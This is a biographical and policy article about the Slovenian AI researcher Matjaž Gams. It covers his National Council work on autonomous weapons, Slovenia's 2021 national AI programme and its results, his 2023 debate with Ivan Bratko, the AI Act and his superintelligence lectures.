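# Matjaž Gams and Slovenia's artificial intelligence policy

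## Gams's career and his term in the National Council, to 2022

Matjaž Gams, born in Ljubljana in 1954, is a Slovenian computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence at the Jožef Stefan Institute, the country's largest public research institute. From 2017 to 2022 he held the science seat in the National Council, the second chamber of Slovenia's parliament, whose members represent local and professional interests.

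Slovenia's AI policy rests mainly on two national documents and one European law. The government adopted the first document, a national programme for AI up to 2025 (hereafter the 2021 programme), on 27 May 2021, while Gams sat in the Council. A strategy up to 2030 follows it. The European law is the AI Act, which sets duties according to the risk of a system or model. *Akt o umetni inteligenci* (2023), a statement by Irena Joveva as a Slovenian member of the European Parliament, described outright bans on the most sensitive uses and clear requirements for high-risk ones. The Act became law after Gams had left the Council. Slovenia's AI researchers also have a professional association, the Slovenian Artificial Intelligence Society (SLAIS). Speaking about this policy would not show that Gams shaped it, and few documents name him.

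### Research career

Gams wrote his undergraduate thesis in 1978 on generating chess endgames and his doctorate in 1989 on using several models together in machine learning, according to *Matjaž GAMS*, the Slovenian Academy of Engineering's member profile of him. He later developed the doctoral idea into what he calls the principle of multiple knowledge, which the academy explains as "more heads know more". His supervisor was Ivan Bratko, who wrote a standard textbook on AI programming. Kapitanovič (2023) reported in the newspaper *Delo* that Bratko also ran the Department of Intelligent Systems at the Jožef Stefan Institute until 2002 and that Gams succeeded him. The academy says Gams became head in 2004, which leaves two years unexplained.

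*Department of Intelligent Systems E-9* (2006), the annual report of the department Gams led at the Jožef Stefan Institute, lists research areas ranging from Slovene speech processing and software agents to data mining and decision support. This work was mostly applied computer science, and it put him in touch with ministries, hospitals and companies. The academy's profile credits him with writing a national programme for electronic and mobile health and handling the introduction of autonomous cars in Slovenia.

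Published biographies differ on whether Gams still heads the department. Some list him as head since 2004 with no end date, but Mitja Luštrek writes in his biography on the Jožef Stefan Institute's website that he has headed it since 2024. *PhD Matjaž Gams*, Gams's entry in the national research register SICRIS, lists him as a full-time employee of the department and as Luštrek's mentor from 2003 to 2007. Gams therefore most likely led the department for about twenty years and then handed it to his former student. Gams now leads a group within the department that works on software agents.

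Gams is editor-in-chief of *Informatica*, a computing journal, and has organised the annual Information Society conference in Ljubljana for more than 27 years. The Jožef Stefan Institute's list of publications names him as co-editor of the conference's volumes on AI and demography, the latter a subject of much of his public work. Biographical summaries also list several trade union posts, without citing a document: vice-president of SVIZ, the union for education, science and culture, president of its higher education and science division, and head of union bodies at his institute.

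### What the National Council can do

The Council has 40 members and cannot pass laws, a power that belongs to the 90-member National Assembly, the directly elected first chamber. Under Article 97 of the constitution, the Council can propose laws to the Assembly and send it non-binding opinions on bills. The Slovenian National Council's bulletin, *Bilten* (2009), carried two proposed laws from its commissions, one on organ transplants and one on subsidised student meals. The Council's *Mnenje k Predlogu zakona o spremembah in dopolnitvah Zakona o zdravstvenem varstvu* (2025) is an opinion on a health insurance bill.

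The suspensive veto has more force. After the Assembly passes a law, the Council can make it vote again, and the second vote needs 46 deputies, a majority of the whole house. *10. IZREDNA SEJA DS RS* (2023), a notice from the Združenje občin Slovenije, an association of municipalities, records that the Council vetoed a package of emergency health measures by 20 votes to 8 in December 2023. A government with a firm majority can usually find the 46 votes, but sometimes it doesn't. Around January 2020, the Council reported that the Assembly had dropped an amendment to the tonnage law after a veto, persuaded that the country would otherwise permanently lose its shipping company.

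A single member has less power than this. He can put questions and initiatives to a ministry through the Council's president, ask a commission of the Council to take up a topic, and hold public meetings in the parliament building. Gams did all of these things. None of them obliges a minister to change anything, so his seat gave him access and official standing, but he had influence only where he could persuade someone with a vote.

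### A case from start to finish

Gams's best-documented action in the National Council concerned a draft law on research and innovation, not AI. The Ministry of Education, Science and Sport published the draft in April 2019 and gave the public 30 days to comment. By the end of the year, Slovenia's large research institutes were complaining in the press that the ministry had altered the draft after the consultation closed. On 13 January 2020, in *Vprašanja in pobudi glede Predloga zakona o znanstvenoraziskovalni in inovacijski dejavnosti*, Gams (2020) asked the ministry for the timetable and whether it would consult researchers again. He also asked whether the late changes could lead to state ownership of the institutes' property, worse conditions for researchers than for professors, and compulsory retirement at 65.

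If the answer to that last question was no, he proposed that the ministry reopen the draft to researchers and show it to the Council, including its member for science, before the government discussed it. In his explanation, he also wrote that the pay of researchers and professors had fallen by 15 per cent relative to the national average over 15 years, and he complained of "anti-intellectualism" in science policy. He relayed an allegation that officials had agreed the late changes with certain trade unions without researchers' knowledge, although he held union posts himself.

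The Council backed his questions on 22 January. A week later the Assembly took note of the resignation of the prime minister, Marjan Šarec, and the government could no longer take bills forward. Jernej Pikalo, the Slovenian minister of education, science and sport, answered on 20 February in his ministry's *Odgovor na Vprašanja in pobudi državnega svetnika dr. Matjaža Gamsa* (2020). He could not give a timetable or respond to the two proposals.

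He disputed most of the complaints but conceded part of them. He argued that there was no nationalisation because the state already owned the property that public institutes manage. But he confirmed that the version in the public consultation had contained an article naming the institutes as owners, and that the ministry had withdrawn it after talks with the ministries of finance and public administration. He called the claim about forced retirement deliberately misleading, but the draft did bar researchers who qualified for a pension from applying to lead projects and programmes funded by the national research agency. Gams therefore obtained information that the institutes could use, but no commitment from the ministry.

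### How much of his Council work concerned AI

The list of causes on Gams's homepage gives much more room to demography and ecology than to AI, and its only AI policy topic is autonomous weapons. It includes "white books" on demography and ecology, a book titled *Slovence izumirajo* ("Slovenians are dying out") and, from 2025, events in parliament on the extinction of small European nations. Next to a link to his National Council reports, Gams notes that a new vaccination law passed at the third attempt, with the help of a public meeting. A search finds no Council document that names him in connection with the law, so the evidence for his role is his own account.

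The surviving Council papers under his name offer limited support for the same conclusion. A Slovenian National Council (2018) plan for a meeting on demography lists Gams as one of about ten speakers, with five minutes each, and as an editor of the accompanying Council brochure. The second item is the research law, and the third, a proposal on autonomous weapons, is the only one on AI that a search found. Three items are too few to show what proportion of his work over a five-year term concerned AI, but they make it hard to describe him as a member who used the Council mainly for AI policy.

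### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. The international campaign against them among AI researchers grew rapidly from 29 July 2015, when Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh presented an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had already signed it, according to *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015). In the letter, which the Future of Life Institute hosts, the signatories called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control" and compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported the bans on chemical and biological weapons.

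The Slovenian AI society SLAIS joined the initiative and held a panel at the Information Society conference with ACM Slovenija, the Slovene Society Informatika and the Slovenian Association for Cognitive Science. The four societies then wrote to the prime minister to ask for his support. Gams organises the conference and describes himself as a co-founder of the national societies for AI and cognitive science, so he had close ties to the groups involved. A search found no document that names him as an author of the letter.

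His own part is clearer from 2018, when he gave an invited lecture at the United Nations in Geneva on the danger of autonomous weapons. The academy's profile and a photo caption in *Delo* both mention the lecture, but neither identifies the meeting. The UN's group of governmental experts on such weapons met in Geneva in April and August that year and is a plausible setting, but no evidence links the lecture to it.

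He then took the subject to the Council. His starting point was very probably the European Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems*, adopted on 12 September 2018 by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. It called for a common EU position that would keep meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapons. At Gams's proposal, the Council's commission for state organisation discussed the Parliament's resolution on these weapons and asked the government what its view of the resolution was and whether any ministry was preparing its own document or statement.

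The Government of Slovenia supported the resolution in its reply of 23 January 2020, *Odgovor na vprašanje Komisije Državnega sveta za državno ureditev* (2020). It wanted international agreement on limiting systems that lack reasonable human control, followed by legislation on how states would supervise their development and use. It regarded the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the expert group meets, as the best forum. At a treaty meeting in November 2019, Slovenia had argued that a human must be able to intervene at every stage of a weapon's operation, and that only the owner or user is responsible for its use and misuse.

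The government's support was conditional on common rules. Without them, it wrote, opposition in principle alone could leave a country militarily weaker and hand the advantage to future adversaries. Slovenia would therefore back a treaty but would not restrain itself first. On the second question, the government described its international work but named no domestic document in preparation. It had been active on the subject since 2017 and had made its first statement to the expert group in August 2018, so its position was largely in place before the commission asked. Gams's proposal got the government to set out that position in writing for the Council, but the government announced no change of policy in its reply.

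Slovenia's President, Nataša Pirc Musar, kept to this line in an address to the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025, warning that nothing good lies ahead if AI hallucinates, that is, produces false output, while in control of automatic weapons (President of Slovenia, 2025). *Weaponization of Technology and human centric approaches* (de Silva de Alwis, 2026) notes that a UN General Assembly committee adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2025 for the third year running, with the support of 156 states. The expert group was still in session in 2026, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026).

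In an undated letter in *Stop autonomous weapons* to Mary Wareham, who was stepping down as coordinator of the international Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Gams wrote that he had discussed these weapons with Slovenian decision-makers for years and "nobody took me seriously". He signed as a member of the National Council and alluded to the pandemic, so the letter probably dates from between 2020 and 2022. His complaint seems at odds with a government reply that endorsed human control and listed numerous meetings. It makes more sense if he wanted Slovenia to reject such weapons whatever other states did, which the government had declined to do.

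In making his case to Wareham, Gams ranked autonomous weapons among the ten existential dangers to civilisation and thought that the danger from AI would be minuscule without them. He also cited his department's estimate that human civilisation will most likely last between 1,000 and 10,000 years, which the researchers derived from the absence of visible aliens. By his own account, that estimate is not about any particular threat, so it does not support the ranking, and he gave no other argument for the ranking.

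He gave a more practical answer to the view that advanced Western countries cannot cope with the populations of rival blocs. He replied that population growth has stalled almost everywhere outside a few African countries, and that armies can gain strength from "intelligence and passive autonomy" without the harmful features of autonomous weapons. He did not define passive autonomy. He evidently did not object to military computing as such, since the research register lists him as head of a project from 2007 to 2009 called *Poveljnikova desna roka* ("The commander's right hand"). In his 2023 debate with Bratko he again opposed autonomous weapons, adding that experts hardly disagree on this but politicians often do.

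The Government of Slovenia's *Nacionalni program spodbujanja razvoja in uporabe umetne inteligence v Republiki Sloveniji* (2021) contains little on lethal autonomous weapon systems, though it includes "LAWS" in its list of abbreviations. The sixth of its ten strategic aims is to strengthen security through the use of AI. Its summary, which sets out the vision and funding, does not mention weapons.

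## The national AI programme of 2021 and Gams's part in it

### How the programme came about

Slovenia wrote the 2021 programme in response to a European initiative. On 10 April 2018 it signed a declaration on AI cooperation with other EU states, and on 7 December the European Commission presented a Coordinated Plan on AI. The Commission encouraged each member state to write a national AI strategy, or add AI to existing ones, and to set out its planned investment and measures. Each state could decide the form and content. According to *Govt adopts national programme on AI by 2025*, a report by the Slovenian press agency STA, Slovenia met an obligation by adopting the programme, but the Commission had only encouraged states to do this.

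The Ministry of Public Administration prepared the programme through a group of officials from across the government, with outside experts. The group had a full draft by 20 August 2020 and approved the final version on 18 December. The government adopted the programme in May 2021, more than a year into its 2020–2025 period. It set ten strategic aims and six priority fields, including health, robotics, language technology and public administration.

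Officials toned down the August draft for the final version. In the draft's summary, the Government of Slovenia ended its list of fields where AI can find new solutions with criminal prosecution "and even war". The final list ends with law enforcement and security. Officials removed the summary's mention of war in the same year that the government answered the Council's question about autonomous weapons. The draft also included a complaint that expert proposals for teaching computing in schools had come to nothing for lack of political will. The final text omits this complaint and cites a project with money from the EU's recovery fund. No document shows who asked for these changes.

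### The list of contributors

The official English text of the Government of Slovenia's *National Programme to Promote the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) opens with the names of the officials and eleven outside experts who prepared it. Ivan Bratko, Gams's former doctoral supervisor, represented the Slovenian Academy of Sciences and Arts. Sašo Džeroski represented SLAIS, which he chaired. Marko Grobelnik represented the Jožef Stefan Institute, and Blaž Zupan represented the computing faculty of the University of Ljubljana. Aleš Završnik came from the Institute of Criminology. The other six came from industry partnerships, the chamber of commerce and a digital coalition.

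Gams is not on the list. He is not in the August draft either, which names the same outside experts except Gregor Papa, who was added in the final version. At least four of the eleven experts worked at Gams's institute. Džeroski represented the institute in the draft but SLAIS in the final version, so the ministry may have been trying to spread the places across organisations. That would have left little room for another researcher from the institute, but this is a guess.

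An appendix to both versions describes the main organisations in Slovenian AI. It lists three research departments under the Jožef Stefan Institute, including Intelligent Systems, which Gams most likely led at the time. It gives a contact person for most organisations, and Gams is not one of them. The government evidently regarded his department as part of the field, but that does not mean he helped write the programme.

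The list is good evidence that Gams had no formal role in drafting the programme. The Slovenian Academy of Engineering credits him with writing a different national programme, on electronic and mobile health, which is easy to confuse with this one.

A search found no comment by Gams on the draft and no record of advice from him, so there is no basis for crediting him with any part of it. The list of names does not rule out informal advice or comments during consultation. STA reported that the ministry's directorate had prepared the draft with "key stakeholders", which could include people outside the working group. Gams also had regular contact with several of the experts and could easily have passed on an opinion. He sat with Bratko, Grobelnik and Zupan on the programme committee of the 2019 Information Society conference. SLAIS's *2018 Porocilo o delu*, the society's annual report, lists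 him and Grobelnik among the organisers of the 2018 conference. He and Bratko were on a committee together again in 2021, according to SLAIS's *24th international multiconference Information Society (IS2021)* (2021).

His seat in the National Council gave him no formal power over the programme either. The government adopted it by its own decision rather than as a law passed by parliament, so the Council could not veto it.

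### The money

The case for spending more rested on a European estimate that Slovenia invested 3.4 euros per head in AI in 2018. This was the fourth-lowest figure in the EU, ahead of Greece, Bulgaria and Croatia. Denmark had the highest, at 42.7 euros. The Slovenian government conceded that missing data partly explained the ranking. The estimate lacked figures for research and development and for the pay of university teachers and computing specialists. These are large items in Slovenia, where AI work is concentrated in public research.

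A rough check suggests that the gap was serious. At 3.4 euros per head, Slovenia, with about 2.1 million people, would have invested about 7 million euros. The government counted about 250 AI researchers, which makes roughly 28,000 euros for each. That sum also had to cover equipment, training and all company spending. Slovenia probably invested little by European standards, but 3.4 euros is too low to serve as a baseline.

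The government planned to spend about 110 million euros of public money over five years, or 52.5 euros per head (10.5 per head a year). On the 2018 figures, that would have placed Slovenia 15th in the EU. But the European estimate covered private as well as public investment, while the 110 million was public money only. The government itself also pointed out that other countries would not stay at their 2018 levels.

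The August draft had a budget of 99.5 million euros. None of the extra 10.5 million went to the aim of supporting research and innovation, which stayed at 40.1 million. Most of the increase went to AI projects in business and the public sector and to technical infrastructure, and the budget for international cooperation rose from 150,000 euros to 1.8 million.

The 110 million was a target in May 2021, because adopting the programme did not secure the money. STA reported that the government told the ministry to prepare a financing plan and identify the sources afterwards, and told the other ministries to include the measures in their own plans as far as their finances allowed.

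### How much the government carried out

In July 2025, when the programme had half a year left to run, consultants working for the ministry of cohesion and regional development checked its results. Čufer Klep, Terzić and Vincekovič (2025) found in *Študija o podpori uvajanju umetne inteligence v gospodarstvo, javno upravo in družbo* that the government had met 28 of the programme's 86 indicators. The table shows their counts alongside the planned budget.

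| Aim | Planned budget, million euros | Indicators met by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Network for research, innovation and use | 0.40 | 5 of 5 |
| Education and staff | 4.10 | 8 of 15 |
| Research and innovation | 40.10 | 1 of 8 |
| AI projects in business, government and society | 47.95 | 1 of 18 |
| Technical infrastructure | 11.58 | 3 of 11 |
| Security | 1.50 | 2 of 5 |
| Public trust | 1.50 | 3 of 7 |
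| Law and ethics | 0.70 | 1 of 7 |
| International cooperation | 1.80 | 2 of 7 |
| National AI observatory | 0.37 | 2 of 3 |

The government fully met only one aim, which had less than half a per cent of the budget. The two largest aims together had 80 per cent of the budget and account for 2 of the 28 indicators met.

These counts are a crude measure because many indicators record only whether something exists. Under law and ethics, for example, the government had promised working groups, research projects and five annual conferences. Čufer Klep and colleagues also judged that AI uptake had gone much further than the indicators suggest. The share of Slovenian companies using AI rose from 12 per cent in 2021 to 21 per cent in 2024, against an EU average of 14 per cent. The public sector did worse, with 11 AI systems in use or preparation in 2025, up from 6 in 2021, while the EU average rose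 from 20 to 27.

Nearly all of the growth in companies came between 2023 and 2024, when the share also jumped in Belgium and the Netherlands, so the main cause was probably something common to all three countries rather than the programme.

The evaluators attributed much of the trouble to poor management. They found no coordination, no single system for tracking progress, and scattered responsibility. Yet in 2021 the government had planned to prevent these problems with a steering committee of state secretaries, a coordinating ministry and a yearly report on results.

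The spending estimates look much better. According to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, a monitoring analysis by the government's working group in November 2024 put investment from 2021 to 2026 at 112.7 million euros, slightly above the original plan, of which 65.3 million was to come from the EU's recovery fund. But the estimate includes money that the government had yet to spend. Over six years, it comes to about 9 euros per person a year, against the 10.5 planned.

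The money was more or less available on paper, but most of the promised results were missing. Poor record-keeping may explain some of the gap, and delay clearly explains some of it. The Ministry of Digital Transformation did not open the call for an AI Competence Centre, which it intended to help carry out the programme, until December 2024. The OECD also noted that the government was renewing the strategy with an emphasis on actions it had not yet taken.

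### What Gams said about funding

A search found no Council speech or union statement in which Gams discussed the AI programme or its budget. His closest published remarks on AI funding are in a review article that appeared on 22 February 2021, after the working group approved the programme but before it was adopted. *Relations between Electronics, Artificial Intelligence and Information Society through Information Society Rules* (Gams and Kolenik, 2021) collects 24 "laws" of computing and society, most of them about exponential growth. The best known is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

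Gams and Kolenik based their point about money on a comparison between electronics and AI. Funding for electronics never stopped, although people often announced the end of Moore's law, because engineers replaced each exhausted technique with another. AI funding "varied a lot". Each time a method such as expert systems, programs built on hand-written rules, reached its limits, the public concluded that machines would never match people, and an "AI winter" followed. They called this pessimism ill-founded from the start, since faster computers were bound to revive the field eventually.

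This is an argument for steady funding, although they did not demand it from any government and wrote nothing about Slovenia's programme or budget. They thanked the Slovenian Research Agency for core funding, so they had an interest in the matter. Their argument does not settle how much a small country should spend, since the faster chips they expected to revive AI come from elsewhere.

Slovenia's own figures only partly fit their account. Funding did swing. According to the Government of Slovenia, the state cut research funding drastically in 2012 and did not restore it to the 2011 level until 2018. But the cut applied to research as a whole, and disappointment with AI does not explain it. Grants for individual projects were scarce in all of computer science, where the agency usually approved one project per call, worth 100,000 euros a year for three years. The government's view on the value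 of patience was close to Gams's. It attributed Slovenia's strength in AI to earlier support for basic research, which pays off only after many years.

In his questions on the research law, Gams had alleged a 15 per cent relative fall in pay. The programme has no figures that would confirm or refute this. The government instead reported that young AI specialists in Slovenian industry earned three to five times as much as they could in public research. It also reported a critical shortage of young researchers and said the public pay system had to change. This supports Gams's general complaint, but the budget included little to address the problem, with 2.5 million euros for young researchers in the public sector and the same for those in industry.

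Gams wrote more about civilisation than about budgets in the conference forewords he co-signed. In 2017 he and Bojan Orel described the information society and AI as being at a crossroads, according to *Elektronsko in mobilno zdravstvo*, a report on that year's conference. Two years later he and Mojca Ciglarič called AI one of the central pillars of human civilisation and asked whether demographic, social and environmental problems would stifle its growth. Their foreword, printed in Fomichov and Fomichova's *Proceedings of the 22nd International Multiconference Information Society* (2019), does not request research money. It does criticise the state, reporting that the conference gave its "information lemon", a prize for the worst move in the field, to the national e-health system.

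He also took an interest in which countries were ahead. His editorial *IJCAI 2018* (Gams, 2018), about a joint AI conference in Stockholm with about 7,000 participants, used the subtitle "Chinese Dominance Established". A few months earlier, the EU states' declaration had given strong international competition as a reason for acting together.

### Slovenia's standing in Europe in 2021

On 16 December 2021, while Slovenia held the presidency of the Council of the EU, Mark Boris Andrijanič, the minister for digital transformation, told a conference in Ljubljana that the country had more AI researchers per head than any other in Europe, according to STA's *Slovenia European leader in AI researchers per capita*. The government had been slightly more cautious in the programme, which counted one researcher in AI and robotics for every 7,000 inhabitants and placed Slovenia among the world leaders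 in that field. For the 250 researchers in AI alone, the ratio is about one for every 8,400 inhabitants. Both figures make a high ranking plausible, but neither the minister nor the programme provided the comparison with other countries needed to show that Slovenia ranked first.

If the ranking is right, Slovenia had an unusually large research community and, even allowing for the missing data, an unusually small budget for it. The programme treated this as a danger, warning that young researchers were leaving for industry and for universities abroad.

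Andrijanič also counted the AI Act among the presidency's achievements. Under Slovenia's chairmanship, officials prepared the first compromise text, a redraft of the Commission's proposal meant to bring governments closer to agreement. A search found no document that connects Gams with this work. The Act was less advanced than the presidency's other digital files. Ministers had endorsed a common position on four of them, including the laws on digital services and digital markets, but on AI they had only the first compromise text.

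## Use, regulation and investment after ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI, an American AI company, released ChatGPT in November 2022, as Gams's term in the National Council was ending. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to process and produce language. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. On 25 March, *Delo* published a joint interview in which Kapitanovič asked Gams and his former supervisor, Ivan Bratko, what such programs could do and where they would lead. The interview is the fullest account found of Gams's views on AI since ChatGPT's release.

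### The debate with Bratko

Bratko and Gams both thought ChatGPT was useful. Bratko called it by far the best program for producing Slovene text, ahead of the many Slovenian projects in the field, and thought it good for school essays, complaints, translations and summaries. Gams had told his students and colleagues to use it whenever they wrote or programmed, and he urged everyone else to start as soon as possible. He drafted scientific texts in everyday language and had the program turn them into academic prose in two seconds, a task he said would have taken him at least a few hours. He also thought the public had missed a large change in programming, which was that people could now get software by describing what they wanted.

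Gams added that users should check the results. Bratko doubted that this was enough, because the program can change the meaning of a text while polishing it, and a user who doesn't know the subject won't notice.

They disagreed mainly about whether the method could go much further. Bratko argued that language models contain no explicit representation of what a text means, and so have practically no chance of sound logical inference. He and his students had tried ChatGPT on simple physics, where it made worse mistakes than primary school pupils, such as the idea that water could stand higher than the rim of its container. He inferred that it would also be bad at programming, and thought it unrealistic to expect it to develop larger useful systems. He did not think more data would help much. He preferred neurosymbolic AI, which combines explicit symbols and rules with neural networks, the learning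 programs behind language models. He conceded that this approach had not yet produced a breakthrough.

Gams pointed to the speed of progress rather than directly answering the argument about meaning. He said GPT-4 already reasoned twice as well, but did not explain how he had measured this. He compared the program to a child who is still learning, and Bratko replied that such a child had little chance of learning anything great. Gams expected the trend to lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Bratko called this nonsense. Gams then agreed that ChatGPT was not superintelligence, but called it a milestone, like a computer's first victory over a human at chess.

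Kapitanovič also asked whether such tools would make people stupider. Gams replied that human intelligence correlates with the use of tools. He said that average intelligence had jumped when mobile phones arrived and had then stagnated for lack of a new tool, so he hoped ChatGPT would raise it again. He cited no study, and a correlation would not show that phones caused the jump.

On bias, Gams, the enthusiast, was more critical of AI than Bratko, the sceptic. Gams gave two examples of models behaving badly, including a Microsoft chatbot that had picked up hate speech from online comments. Bratko defended COMPAS, a program that advises American judges, against the news organisation ProPublica's charge that it discriminated by ethnic origin. He was inclined to agree with researchers who considered ProPublica's analysis mistaken, and said that a skewed result would at most indicate bias in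 judges' past decisions.

Bratko wanted a law requiring a label on every computer-generated text. He feared a flood of misleading text, political messages tailored to each recipient, and online fraud that people could no longer recognise by its clumsy writing. Gams remarked that people always try to restrict and criticise new things, whether cars, steam engines or AI. Gams did not say outright that he opposed the label, and Bratko answered that he wanted to remove harmful effects, not abolish the technology.

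Gams did accept some limits. He had no doubt that people must know where training data comes from, though Bratko went further and wanted commissions to judge which data developers may use. Gams opposed autonomous weapons, as he had for years. He agreed with Bratko that AI should not have the status of a living being, but thought people would have to reconsider once a program passes the Turing test, which measures whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. He said that nobody may simply switch off a dog, and asked what that would mean for a truly conscious program.

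### How the forecasts have held up

Gams was right about what the models would be able to do, and Bratko, who expected them to fail at programming and logical inference, was wrong. By late 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had solved famous open problems in mathematics. Bratko's physics examples were fair evidence about the program he tested, but he treated them as evidence about the whole method.

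His doubts about data have held up better. Much of the later progress came from training models on problems with checkable answers, giving them time to reason and letting them use other software, rather than from training them on more web text. Some mathematical systems also pair a language model with a program that checks every step of a proof, which is close to the combination Bratko favoured. But language models are still at the centre of these systems, so they did learn something valuable from their training data.

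Gams's forecast of superintelligence is still open. In 2023 he set no date and told readers only that they would see in a few years. AI's abilities remain uneven and fall short of superintelligence, which would surpass humans in nearly all intellectual work. At a round table in Ljubljana in October 2026, the computer scientist Marko Robnik Šikonja said that AI is especially successful where the rules are clear, as in mathematics, and much less certain where a question requires understanding social relations, according to Primorske novice's *Umetno inteligenco uporabljata že skoraj dve tretjini prebivalcev Slovenije* (2026).

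At the same event, Bratko said that people can judge a machine's understanding much as they judge a person's, by its answers and conduct, and that AI systems should be able to justify what they say. In 2023 he had faulted language models for lacking a representation of meaning, regardless of their answers. That lack matters less under the standard he described in 2026. Primorske novice did not report whether he had changed his mind about superintelligence.

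His fear of misleading text is harder to check. In early 2026, 72 per cent of Slovenia's residents had come across untrue or doubtful content online, but the survey did not separate AI-generated content from the rest.

### The AI Act

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to use the AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. In October 2025 Slovenia's parliament approved a law to apply the Act. The law divides supervision among bodies including the communications agency, the Information Commissioner and the Bank of Slovenia. It also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which developers can test a system under temporary special rules while the regulator learns how it works.

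A search under Gams's name found no statement by him on the Act, or on Europe's position relative to the United States and China since ChatGPT's release. His remarks to *Delo* do not establish his view of the Act, because they could be used to present him as either a supporter or a critic. The Act requires makers of generative systems to mark their output as artificial, which resembles the label he was unenthusiastic about. It also requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, which resembles the openness he demanded.

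Gams has come closest to addressing AI regulation in a conference paper, *Intelligent Revolution* (Gams, 2024). He described AI as racing ahead while human progress stagnates, held back by "decadent ideologies" and harmful social trends. In the full text, published with the conference's other cognitive science papers in *Kognitivna znanost* (Slana Ozimič, Trpin et al., 2024), he wrote that the debates over biased algorithms, privacy and lost jobs show a need for "robust governance frameworks". He also raised the risk to financial stability if markets rely on AI, and unequal access to AI tools in schools, but he named no law and proposed no rule of his own.

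The consultants who reviewed the 2021 programme recommended less restrictive rules, above all on access to data and on linking databases. Olga Markič, a philosopher at the University of Ljubljana, was more cautious at the round table of October 2026, saying she was very sceptical of AI intervening in matters of people and society.

### "Superintelligence is coming"

Gams has developed his forecast into a lecture. The abstract of the version for MIPRO, a Croatian technology convention, is titled *Superintelligence is Coming* (Gams, 2025) and appears on an organisers' page dated 24 May 2025. The abstract for a university faculty in Skopje, *Superintelligence is coming* by Gams, is undated. It must be later than 2022, since the biography beneath it describes his term in the Council as over. It most likely also dates from about 2025, because it matches the MIPRO text almost point by point, including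 the description of HomeDOCtor, his team's medical assistant.

In both abstracts, Gams expects that superintelligence could arrive within a few years and bring a new phase of human civilisation. He draws on Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who has long predicted that machines will overtake people. His political argument is that existing tools could already do a great deal, but society is too slow to adopt them. He names education, health care and public administration as the places to start.

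Gams and Mojca Ciglarič, who chair the Information Society conference's two main committees, had expressed similar optimism in an October 2024 foreword. They wrote that ChatGPT and tools like it were opening the way to superintelligence and the singularity, the point at which technological change outruns human control or prediction. They expected both to define how civilisation flourishes, and wrote that AI offers solutions to nearly every challenge people face. They also wrote that the information society must be safe and inclusive.

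Figures that Primorske novice took from Slovenia's statistics office suggest that individuals are not slow to adopt AI. The rows on people show the share using generative AI in the first quarter of each year, and the last row shows the share of companies using AI.

| Group | 2025, per cent | 2026, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| All residents | 38 | 62 |
| People in work | 43 | 71 |
| People aged 65 to 74 | 10 | 28 |
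| Pensioners | 9 | 30 |
| Companies | 22 | 38 |

Most of this use is simple. The most common purpose was searching for information, at 58 per cent, while 7 per cent used AI for programming, the use that had impressed Gams most in 2023.

His complaint applies much better to institutions. Only 9 per cent of companies had written instructions or guidelines for using AI. A survey that the government cites in its 2030 strategy found that 88 per cent of children aged 12 to 15 had used AI tools, and three quarters of those users had used them for schoolwork. In February 2026 the National Council's education commission and the Slovenian Academy of Sciences and Arts were still discussing how the school system should respond, according to Državni svet's *Posvet Umetna inteligenca v izobraževanju* (2026). A search found no evidence that Gams took part in the discussion.

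Adoption may also be slow for reasons that the lecture's abstracts leave out. In a 2025 survey of companies for the Ministry of Digital Transformation, 66 per cent said a lack of knowledge held them back, 55 per cent a lack of money and 47 per cent a lack of data. Urging people to start at once might help with the lack of knowledge, but not with the lack of money or data.

### HomeDOCtor

HomeDOCtor, a medical assistant based on a large language model, is Gams's main example of AI in public service. In his 2024 paper he wrote that his institute's team was in the last phases of donating a "home doctor system" to all Slovenians, presumably the same program. By May 2025 he described it as running around the clock in Slovenia.

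Gams also credits HomeDOCtor with an IQ of 150. The MIPRO abstract presents this as an estimate of the program's IQ, while the Skopje abstract uses it as a comparison for the program's reasoning ability. Neither names the test. About one person in 2,300 scores that high on the usual scale, but an IQ score is a poor measure of medical performance. A patient needs to know how often the program recognises a serious illness and how often it sends someone to the emergency room unnecessarily. The abstracts don't include these figures, the number of users or a comparison with doctors. They are good evidence that Gams regards HomeDOCtor as a model for the health service, but they do little to show that it works well enough to be one.

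Regulation could matter more for HomeDOCtor than for anything else in Gams's programme. Under the AI Act, AI counts as high-risk when it is part of a medical device that needs outside certification. Whether HomeDOCtor qualifies would depend on what its makers say it is for, and Gams does not discuss this in either abstract. Public trust is another obstacle. In a 2024 national opinion survey, Slovenians were unfavourable to automating medical procedures with AI and to having no choice but to deal with AI instead of a person. HomeDOCtor is easier to accept than either because it is free and people may ignore its advice, so the survey does not rule out demand for it.

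### The 2030 strategy

The Government of Slovenia's 2030 strategy, *NsUI 2030*, gives new emphasis and the most weight to sovereignty, a subject Gams hardly touches. Officials use the term to mean that Slovenia should have its own computing power, data and language technology and depend less on commercial providers. They tie this closely to the Slovene language, writing that if the state fails to secure top-quality Slovene in AI, the language will begin to decline and disappear, and with it the nation and the state. Gams has warned for years that Slovenians are dying out, but his argument is about birth rates, and no document connects him with this passage.

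The strategy is somewhat at odds with his advice to *Delo*'s readers. The tools he told everyone to use came from American companies, and Bratko had just said that one of these tools wrote better Slovene than any domestic program. If that is still true, the case for a Slovenian model rests mostly on control, since users would get better text elsewhere.

The government's view of AI's long-term future is closer to Gams's than to the one Bratko held in 2023. Officials write that current progress is opening the way to general AI, meaning AI that can do any cognitive task a person can. But they list dangers that Gams leaves out of his lecture abstracts, including the concentration of political power and a threat to humanity's survival if such systems do not share human values.

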